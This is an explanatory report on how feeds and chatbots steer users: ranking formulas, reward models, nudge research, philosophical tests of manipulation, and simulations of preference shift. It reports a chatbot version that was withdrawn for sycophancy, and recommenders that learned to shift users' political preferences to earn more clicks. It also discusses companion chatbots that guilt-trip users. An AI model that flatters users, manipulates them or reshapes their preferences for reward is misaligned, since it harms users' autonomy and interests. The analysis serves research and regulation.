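# Behavioural steering and nudging by recommender and conversational systems: how it works and how it is regulated

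## How recommenders and chatbots choose what people see, and what a nudge is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video or the products on a shop's front page. A conversational system is a chatbot or assistant that answers in dialogue, and today it usually runs on a large language model. Companies tune both on how people respond. For recommenders, the response is mostly an engagement signal, meaning recorded behaviour such as a click, a like or watch time. For chatbots, it is more often a person's rating of an answer. Because tuning favours whatever gets the wanted response, both kinds of system can change what people do, believe or want. This is called steering, a general term for any systematic effect of a system's choices on its users, whether or not anyone intended it.

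Governments have begun to legislate against some forms of steering. The European Union has relevant rules in its AI Act, Digital Services Act, data protection law and consumer law, and the United States and China also have rules. Many of these rules depend on how a system works, for instance whether a feed uses personal data or what its operator set it to maximise.

### Inside a feed

LinkedIn has described its feed in enough detail to follow a single request from start to finish. When a member opens the app, the system has a few hundred milliseconds to respond, which is too little time to examine every post, so it narrows the field in stages. For posts from outside the member's network, *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes a first stage that picks 2,000 candidates from hundreds of millions within a few milliseconds. Posts from the member's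 connections and followed accounts come in separately, and *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, 2026) reports that they make up over 70% of impressions (an impression is one post shown once to one person). A "pre-ranking" step then cuts the candidates to a few hundred.

A model that needs more computation then ranks the candidate posts. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes in up to 1,000 of the member's recent impressions, each paired with the member's response. It typically scores 512 candidates per request. For each candidate, it estimates the probability of every action of interest, chiefly a "long dwell" (staying on the post beyond a set time) and a "contribution" (a like, comment or share). The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by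 the total. Business rules then adjust the list before the member sees it.

The social network X works in much the same way. The description that X (2026) published alongside the code of its "For You" feed lists fifteen predicted actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author, and gives the score as a sum:

Final score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. A post that many people would report therefore ranks lower, even if many others would like it. After adding up the weighted values, the system lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

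A small invented example shows how much the weights affect the order of posts. Suppose a feed has three posts to order and counts only likes and replies. The model has predicted how likely this user is to like each post and how likely they are to reply to it. A like has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
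|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| An explainer on tax | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| A provocation about politics | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, the photo ranks first and the provocation last. With a reply weight of 5, the order is fully reversed (the provocation scores 1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.35). The provocation overtakes the photo once the reply weight passes 3, and the explainer overtakes the photo at 4. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both columns, and only the reply weight, which the company sets, has changed.

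Real weights can be much more lopsided than this. When Twitter (now X) published code in 2023, a former Facebook data scientist found a file that gave a reply many times the weight of a like, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. X's 2026 description gives the formula and the signs of the weights but not their sizes. In it, X also says it has removed every hand-made feature and lets a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, work out relevance from each user's history. This makes the code tidier but less informative. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, points out that readers of earlier versions could find explicit preferences in the source code, whereas any such preference is now inside the trained model.

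In the last stage, LinkedIn logs each impression and what the member did, and those logs become new training examples. The system keeps only a random tenth of the impressions that got no click, since there are so many. Hertel and colleagues report that LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily in this way. The model therefore learns from posts that an earlier version selected, and gets no data on how members would have responded to the rest. Popularity also reinforces itself to some degree, because the models use signals of how popular a post already is, which the engineers found they could not do without.

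To decide whether a new model is better, the company runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen members get the new version and the others keep the old one. The new LinkedIn ranker raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. The gains were largest among daily users and undetectable among new members, for whom the model has little data. These two measures are the feed's key metrics, but they don't show whether members thought their time was well spent, or whether the tuning matches the feed to what people want or gradually changes what they want.

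### How a chatbot gets its manner

A chatbot writes its answer piece by piece instead of picking from a stock of posts. Its manner (how warm it is, how readily it agrees, when it refuses) comes from several rounds of training and from instructions given at the time of use.

The developer first pre-trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no consistent style, and may well respond to a question with a list of similar questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next. It fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and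 poorly rated ones less likely.

Many of those ratings go back to people. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use the picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that people would prefer answer A to answer B:

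P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater would prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. The chatbot is then trained to produce answers that score highly on the reward model, which can rate far more answers than people could read. The reward model is liable to learn the raters' biases too, such as a preference for long, confident or flattering answers.

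Chatbots also depend on how different signals are weighted. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer, and says the relative weighting of such signals shapes how the model behaves. In April 2025 the company added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. As with the three posts above, changing the weights changed what people saw, but in a chatbot the weights affect what the system writes rather than the order of other people's posts.

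Two further influences act only while someone is using the chatbot. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Memory carries details from earlier conversations into the present one. Neither changes the trained model, but both change its answers quickly. OpenAI used the system prompt to reduce the flattery late on a Sunday night, while the full return to the old model, which began on the Monday, took about a day. Memory also makes a chatbot personal in the way a feed is, since two people can ask the same question and get different answers. Training updates are less frequent for chatbots than for feeds. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, while LinkedIn makes them daily.

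### Nudges, dark patterns and hypernudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call the way options are presented to people "choice architecture". A nudge is any aspect of it that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", as quoted by the legal scholar Karen Yeung in *'Hypernudge'* (2016). Their stock example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Removing the cake would be a ban and charging extra for it would be similar to a tax, so neither is a nudge.

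The order of a feed easily passes this test, because a user can still reach the four-hundredth post by scrolling. Yeung makes the same point about search engines, whose users are free to look through hundreds of thousands of ranked pages but in practice visit those on the first page or two. Thaler and Sunstein had the chooser's own good in mind, but the definition doesn't specify who benefits, so a shop that puts sweets beside the till is nudging just as much as the cafeteria is.

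A dark pattern, or deceptive design, is an interface design that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. A typical example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Dark patterns are defined by their outcome, whatever means they use, so some are also nudges and some are not. The phone call would fail Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge if the trouble of making it counts as a real burden. A pre-ticked box for paid insurance is a nudge, because it removes no option and one click undoes it, but it is also a dark pattern if it sells insurance to people who would never have ticked the box themselves.

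Yeung's own term, hypernudge, concerns how a nudge is produced. She uses it for a nudge that is personalised and continuously updated from data. She contrasts a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. The hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances. It is an odd example of a nudge, since it works by making speeding uncomfortable and possibly expensive. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, suggests another based on the car's position and live traffic data. In Yeung's account, the data in a hypernudge flows in three directions. The system adjusts the choices it offers a person in response to their behaviour and surroundings. It also sends data back to the choice architect, who can store it and use it for something else. Finally, it adjusts the person's choices again in response to trends across the whole population.

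LinkedIn's feed does all of this, using individual histories, logs and popularity signals. A chatbot with memory does at least the first. A hypernudge need not leave the user worse off, and Google Maps mostly gets people home sooner. But a hypernudge can also carry a dark pattern, for example if a shop showed a false countdown only to customers whose records suggest that they buy under pressure.

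Yeung considers hypernudges "extremely powerful and potent", partly because one change at a company like Facebook can affect millions of people at once. She also discusses the criticism that nudges are manipulative when they exploit weaknesses in reasoning, though accounts of manipulation differ on exactly what qualifies. How powerful hypernudges are is an empirical question, and the answer is contentious even for ordinary, static nudges.

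### How large ordinary nudge effects are

The largest claim for nudging comes from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022), which pooled over 450 effects from more than 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants. It reported an average effect of *d* = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, where *d* is the difference between the averages of the nudged and control groups in standard deviations. At 0.43, the average nudged person would score above about two-thirds of the people who got no nudge. Interventions that rearrange the options, such as setting a default, had larger effects than those that only inform or remind. They are also the closest to what a feed does.

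These averages come from published studies, and journals tend to prefer studies that found an effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this preference and lowered the average from 0.43 to 0.04. The title slightly overstates the result, because the data fitted "no effect" and "some effect" almost equally well for the overall average. When the team used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence of a real effect. The evidence pointed to an average of zero for nudges that only inform, and was inconclusive for those that rearrange the options.

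An average near zero is also compatible with some nudges working well, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychology, takes this point much further. The correction assumes that true effects spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies that nearly as many nudges backfire as work. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. Perhaps the failures went unpublished, or perhaps there were few of them and most nudges do very little while some do a lot. The data alone cannot show which explanation is right. The post also examines the study with the strongest evidence in the set (*d* = 3.08), which found that cafeteria customers ate more when the portions were larger. The finding is sound, but the effect size is inflated because many customers finished the dish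 and so had the same score, which shrank the standard deviation. It is also unclear whether a bigger portion counts as a nudge. A single average across studies this different probably isn't very informative.

For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial, whatever the result, that two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States had run. These units test nudges for government bodies, and the data cover 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17.5% to 19%. In trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, from roughly 26% to 35%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

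Of these figures, 1.4 points is the best guide to what a typical letter or reminder from a public body will achieve. It is a weaker guide to the effect of a feed, which rearranges options for the same person many times a day and keeps the arrangements that work. Recommender engineers also look for small gains. Gupta reports that a 2.5% rise in time spent on content was well above the usual result of experiments on the feed of LinkedIn, which has 1.2 billion members.

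## Telling persuasion, nudging and manipulation apart

Whether a system influences people acceptably is a separate question from how much it influences them. A doctor who explains an operation well may change a patient's mind completely, while a clumsy guilt trip may have no effect. A law against manipulation therefore needs a test for the kind of influence as well as its size. Philosophers have proposed several such tests, which give conflicting results when applied to feeds and chatbots.

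### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish persuasion, coercion and deception using the example of a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales team to work longer hours. If she argues that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would earn the team more commission, she is using rational persuasion, because she gives her staff reasons they can weigh for themselves. Offering overtime pay is also rational persuasion, since they can turn it down. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, because she has left them only one acceptable option. If she makes that threat without the authority to sack anybody, she is deceiving them, because she causes them to believe something false.

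Coercion leaves a person's judgement intact. Staff threatened with the sack understand their situation, which is why they comply. Manipulation usually interferes with judgement, and deception is only one way of doing so. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a flight by telling them truthfully about recent plane crashes.

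The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives examples that count against defining manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. A graphic film about texting while driving may contain no new information, and a smart suit at an interview is little evidence of how someone usually dresses. These influences don't work purely by giving reasons, yet they don't seem manipulative. Nudges also vary. A nutrition label simply informs, but it is less clear how to classify a surgeon's choice to quote a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate because patients agree more readily to the first.

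### Three tests for manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator affects a person's decision without their awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness such as a bias or a low mood. Exploiting a weakness isn't strictly necessary, though they worry more about influence that targets an individual's own weaknesses. They do require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. An influence can be open even if people don't know the psychology behind it, as long as they can roughly tell what it is for. Smokers, for example, can easily guess why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put the warnings there, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the influence would count as hidden.

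Some real cases are clear under this test. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt anxious or useless, and how advertisers could use those moments. Susser and colleagues call such targeting manipulative "beyond any doubt", though Facebook denied doing it. They don't object in the same way to Uber telling a driver who is about to log off that he is $10 away from making $330, because he can see the message's purpose. AI researchers still use the hidden-influence view. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them.

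However, some manipulation seems to happen in plain sight. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels, even though his tactic may be obvious to her. Susser and colleagues would call an open guilt trip coercion if the target could not resist it. If she could, they would say she was merely moved by bad reasons. This keeps their definition consistent, but most people would still call the father manipulative. It also lets a designer easily avoid the charge of manipulation by having the software plead openly.

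Klenk also objects that, on this view, a car salesman's flattery is not manipulation if the buyer sees through it, so the verdict on the salesman depends on how perceptive the buyer is. Susser and colleagues partly avoid the problem by judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people, even if they do not always succeed.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, looks instead at what the influencer is trying to do to the other person's mind. He describes belief, desire and emotion as three psychological levers, each with an ideal setting. People should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant, want most what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that fit the situation. Someone manipulates another person by trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator considers its ideal setting. Suppose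 Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He is manipulating her because he is trying to make her give his wishes more weight than their agreement allows, even though she already knows where he wants to eat and he is hiding nothing.

Because the test depends on the influencer's own view, it does not easily handle the case of Janice's father, who sincerely thinks that she ought to feel guilty. Pressure is a more general problem for the test. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is appropriate, yet this is plainly emotional blackmail. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses a broader theory, from Noggle's 2025 book, that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Under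 pressure, the mistake is to act against one's own better judgement. That covers people who give in to nagging and regret it, but it is less convincing for the wife, who may be right to eat the food.

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. It has two conditions:

- The influencer aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method.
- The influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

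For example, a meditation app's notifications are manipulative if the designers chose them to raise engagement no matter what, but not if they chose them to show users that they have reason to meditate. The influence can be open or hidden, and the designers need not want the user to make a mistake. Klenk's account covers the guilt trip and the blackmail, but it also covers a great deal of ordinary life, including much of advertising and a good deal of parenting. Klenk accepts this, and says that manipulation in his sense is often permissible. The drawback is that showing something to be manipulative no longer gives much reason to think it is wrong.

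### Software without intentions

All three tests refer to someone's aims or intentions, which a ranking model does not have in any ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out content, layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour. Companies do something similar when they tune a feed with A/B tests. This process could well produce features that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them deliberately.

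One response is to drop the requirement of intention. Another is to keep it and conclude that software on its own never manipulates anyone. According to the encyclopedia, many people are likely to dislike both. Some philosophers compromise by saying that software manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like". Klenk's test is another option, since a system can lack any concern for reasons without intending anything. We can also ask whether the designers took enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This is practical because courts already know how to hold a company responsible for carelessness.

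Carroll and colleagues break manipulation into four dimensions that researchers can try to measure separately: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They focus mainly on manipulation that designers did not plan.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what and checking for a path from the system's action, through something about the person, to the reward. For example, a feed that maximises watch time over a week has a path through mood, because today's videos affect the viewer's mood, which affects how much they watch tomorrow. The path doesn't prove that the feed exploits mood, since the model may have too little data or training to find the pattern.

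Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for systems that reliably act on such an incentive. By their definition, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about a mind. There is no agreed way to measure intent. One proposed test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If sad videos stopped keeping sad viewers watching, a feed that the company retrains daily would soon stop favouring those videos, but a frozen copy of the model would keep favouring them. The test's outcome may therefore depend on whether the training process counts as part of the system. Another definition, modelled on criminal law, requires the system to foresee the result. A ranking model predicts watch time but need not represent sadness, so under this definition it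 might intend to keep people watching without intending to exploit their mood.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system or say yes because the question prompted them to. Even the engineers may not know what a model has learned to do. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. That seems too neat, since Janice knew about the pressure and may not have welcomed it, but could still have gone to New York. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies incentives, intent and covertness to the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative", also warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness.

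To measure harm, researchers need to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Not every change in a person is harmful, because people change anyway and a news feed may leave them better informed. Researchers have tried to estimate how someone's preferences would have shifted without the recommender. But the alternative could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and choosing between them involves a value judgement. Manipulation also doesn't always leave people worse off. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who secretly arrange for someone to see articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the person worries about gaining weight and has already agreed that they shouldn't drink that evening. They count this as manipulation even though the person makes a better choice.

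Carroll and colleagues do not combine the four factors into a definition. The factors are most useful for identifying what people disagree about. For example, two people who argue over whether a feed is manipulative may agree about its incentives and differ only on whether the result is harmful.

### Four cases

The differences between the tests are easier to see in particular cases. The four cases below are simplified, and each verdict applies a test as its author states it.

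| Case | Hidden influence | Attempt to induce a faulty state of mind | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app makes new profiles public by default | Only if it conceals the setting or its purpose | Only if the company counts on users overlooking it | Yes, in most cases |
| A feed learns that sad videos hold a sad user | Hidden, but nobody intended to hide it | No, because nobody attempted it | Yes |
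| A chatbot argues accurately for a vaccine | No, if its purpose is clear | No | Depends on why it uses accurate arguments |
| A companion says it will be lonely if the user leaves | Yes, if the user misunderstands the line or its purpose | Yes, if a designer meant to cause unwarranted guilt | Yes |

Whether a default setting is manipulative depends much on the details. If the sign-up page shows the choice clearly, users know about it and can change it, though many won't bother. If the company puts the setting three menus down because it expects nobody to look there, it is relying on users to miss a relevant fact, which counts as manipulation on Noggle's test too. Klenk's test is stricter. A default works mainly because people leave things as they are, so whoever sets it is rarely trying to show users a reason. Klenk would therefore also call it manipulative, though presumably harmless, for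 an app to make profiles private by default to protect people. He takes the same view of the cafeteria nudge.

The feed is the hardest case for any test that requires an intention. To the user it may be just like the advertising described in the Facebook document, since it uses their low mood to hold their attention without their knowledge, but no one planned it. If an engineer discovers the pattern and the company keeps it because watch time is up, the company then has an intention. But this makes the verdict depend on what staff know, which gives them a reason not to look. In the terms used by Carroll and colleagues, the incentive is clear and the covertness is high, but intent is open to dispute, and so is harm, since some sad people find sad videos comforting.

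The vaccine chatbot seems to be persuading, because its claims are true and relevant and the user can check them. Its influence would be hidden if it presented itself as a neutral adviser while the vaccine's manufacturer was paying for it. It would fail Noggle's test if it selected true facts to create a false impression. Under Klenk's test, even good arguments can be manipulative. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he counts as manipulative a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment. A chatbot tuned only to raise vaccination rates might be in a similar position if it uses accurate arguments simply because they work. It sounds odd to say that such a chatbot manipulates users by giving them good reasons, but this makes more sense as a warning about the system, because the same tuning would favour a frightening anecdote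 as soon as anecdotes worked better.

The companion applies pressure openly, as Janice's father did. But if the software feels nothing, its statement is false, and any user who believes the statement is being deceived. The purpose may also be hidden, if the user hears affection in a line that the company wrote to keep people talking. Noggle's test fits closely, because it is a mistake to feel guilty about abandoning something that cannot be lonely. The test applies most clearly when a person wrote the line. If the chatbot learned to say such things in training, Noggle's test has the same problem as it did with the feed, although Klenk's does not. A user who knows it is pretence and enjoys it is harder to classify, and how users actually respond is a question for research on companion chatbots.

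Of the three tests, only Klenk's clearly covers the feed, so it best fits systems that nobody fully directs. It is too broad to serve as a ban by itself, since it also covers the private-by-default app. To pick out the influence that people object to, it needs another condition, most obviously that the influence works on a weakness.

### If all presentation steers, can steering be wrong?

Defenders of nudging have an argument that seems to rule out objections of this kind. Step by step, it runs as follows:

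1. Anyone who offers people options has to present them in some way.
2. Any way of presenting them makes some choices more likely than others.
3. So anyone who offers options influences what people choose.
4. Nobody does wrong merely by doing something unavoidable.
5. So influencing choices through presentation is not wrong in itself.
6. To choose a presentation deliberately is only to replace an accidental influence with a planned one.
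7. So steering people deliberately is not wrong in itself either.

The argument is sound as far as step 5. A doctor must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a feed must put something at the top. Even if the posts were shuffled, one would still come first. Some steering is therefore unavoidable, so it makes no sense to object to steering as such.

Steps 6 and 7 are weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with a story about a subway carriage so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones, on his way to a job interview, sees a rival for the job standing by the door and bumps him out of the carriage just as the door closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse this bump, which Jones chose for its effect. Similarly, a feed has to put some video first, but it doesn't have to be the one a sad person will find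 hardest to leave.

This answer also applies when nobody intended anything. Suppose the training process kept a pattern of recommendations because it raised watch time by acting on people's low moods. That weakness then helps explain why a user sees those videos, even if no engineer ever thought about it. A newest-first feed might show the same person the same sad video, but not because they were sad. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) also focuses on the process. He argues for a right against actions that significantly alter people's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change.

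A defender of nudging could reply that family, culture and advertising have always influenced people through their weaknesses too. Susser and colleagues accept that society frames every choice, for instance when it discourages girls from technical careers. But they think online manipulation is different because it uses information about a particular person to exploit that person's vulnerabilities, and because it is easy to identify who benefits. The first difference is partly a matter of degree, since a good salesman also studies his customers, though not millions of them at once.

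It is harder to tell a weakness from an interest. Watch time doesn't show whether a video comforted someone or kept them up until three in the morning. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and having the recommender take the answer into account. If someone asks for less time and the feed continues to hold their attention, that is good evidence that it is exploiting a weakness. But the company running the feed would have to do the asking, and it may lose money if it acts on what users say.

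## Why optimised recommendation can change what people want

People's tastes depend partly on what they have already seen, but engineers usually build a recommender as if each user had fixed preferences for the system to discover. The system shows items, logs the clicks and gets better at predicting the next one, although those clicks partly reflect its own earlier choices. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed or said. If users with certain preferences are easier to satisfy and so click more, a system rewarded for clicks over a long period earns more reward by moving users towards those preferences.

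### One user and two items

Suppose a recommender shows one of two items in each round. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.5, however often it appears. For item B, the probability starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 with each showing, up to 0.9.

| Rounds counted | Expected clicks if it always shows A | Expected clicks if it always shows B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
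| 20 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

In the first five rounds B earns 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.50 = 2.0 clicks. It reaches 0.9 clicks per round on its thirteenth showing and stays there for the remaining seven of the 20 rounds. Mixing the two items never earns more than the better of showing only A or only B, because every round spent on A delays B's growth. A recommender should therefore always show A if it counts fewer than nine rounds, and always show B if it counts more. The rows of the table differ only in the planning horizon, which is the number of future interactions a system counts when it chooses its next action.

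The arithmetic is the same whether the user is acquiring a taste for jazz or for conspiracy theories, but it depends on the user coming to like B more with repetition. If repetition bored them instead, A would be the better choice for the system over any time horizon.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version for simple settings in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can switch only one way. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, switching yields more total reward over a long enough horizon, even if it lowers reward at first. In the example, where B eventually earns 0.9 a round and A earns 0.5, the horizon must be at least ten rounds.

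### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine recommenders that learn by reinforcement learning, which can credit an action with rewards that arrive many steps later. They start with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A causal diagram of recommendation therefore needs a hidden variable for what the user is really interested in. Adding it opens a second route from the system's action to its reward:

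- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → the user's interests → later clicks → later reward

Designers want a recommender to earn its reward by matching users' existing interests, but it gets the same reward for a click gained by changing those interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its reward by changing the user's interests. A system "exploits" it if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests. This is a precise form of a proposed test for intent, which asks whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The definition of exploitation is hard to apply outside a simulation, because nobody can train a second system in a world where recommendations don't affect interests.

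The simulated recommender offers a user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trains on five types of user. The "strong left" type, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Tampering is possible because the simulation assumes that articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a limit of 75%. This assumption greatly simplifies a real finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

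For left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying out left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. By the second half these users had become more left-wing, and it showed them mainly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to exploit the centrist's preferences, so it recommended what the centrist already liked. The same three phases appeared with types of user it had not trained on.

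Because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, the simulation shows that a learning system will find a way to get more clicks by changing users' preferences if there is one, but not that real users can be changed this way. They also tested a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source did best. It got a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the tampering strategy even though a mostly harmless one was about as good. But it also suggests that ruling out tampering might lose a platform few clicks.

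A platform could also change users' preferences on purpose. The master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) simulates recommenders with rewards designed to push users' political beliefs apart or together. The thesis presents this as a future risk and is not meant to prove that anyone does it now.

### Drift without planning

One objection is that most feeds don't plan ahead. LinkedIn's ranker scores a post by the responses it is likely to get from the member now, and X's ranker works in much the same way. In the example above, such a system would always choose A.

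It would do so only until something disturbed it. Suppose B gets five showings for an unrelated reason, such as a promotion or a random trial. The user's chance of clicking on B is now 0.55, so after the next retraining even a recommender that looks one step ahead prefers B, and each further showing adds to B's lead. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which something similar seems to have happened. A platform ran a temporary campaign for a social purpose, the recommender learned from what users did during it, and the changes in engagement outlasted the campaign. The paper traces these changes partly to the feed giving different categories of content more room. The experiment measured engagement, though, so it is unclear how far users' underlying wants had changed.

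Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse this kind of loop mathematically. In their simulation, a user has an interest score μ for each item and clicks with probability 1 / (1 + e^−μ). For many items, a click raises the score a little and not clicking lowers it, so each click makes the next more likely. They prove that if interest moves in limited steps, tends to rise once it is high and tends to fall once it is low, then showing the item endlessly will drive interest permanently towards an extreme, which they call degeneracy.

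They then compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100 over 5,000 steps. Interests drifted most slowly when the items were selected at random. They drifted much faster when the recommender had exact information about the user's current interests and showed the favourites, which involves no planning. Only a recommender given information on which items would shift interests fastest caused more drift. Two standard algorithms that balance favourites against untried items fell between random selection and showing favourites. Except under random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

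More accurate prediction can therefore speed up the drift. Adding randomness does not reliably slow it. A small amount made the drift under the well-informed recommender faster, by uncovering items whose appeal grew more quickly, while larger amounts slowed it. The best remedy in the simulations was continual exploration combined with a steady supply of new items, so that no item has to appear indefinitely. The model also applies to categories of items, where this remedy is harder to use because new topics are much scarcer than new posts.

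The result depends on the direction of the feedback, as a simpler version of the model makes clear:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If k is above zero, interest generally grows or falls without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, as it might be for someone who tires of repetition, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears. Jiang and colleagues accept that whether interests degenerate depends on how the user responds to exposure, and that the recommender only speeds this up or slows it down. Most people have both kinds of interest, such as songs they tire of after many plays and subjects that keep drawing them further in.

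### When selection does the planning

A short-sighted system can come to shift users' preferences through retraining or through its developers' choice between versions. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A feed judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its user base more predictable, either by changing people's interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. A learner that sees only the immediate result of each action behaves as if this incentive did not exist, so Krueger and colleagues call it hidden.

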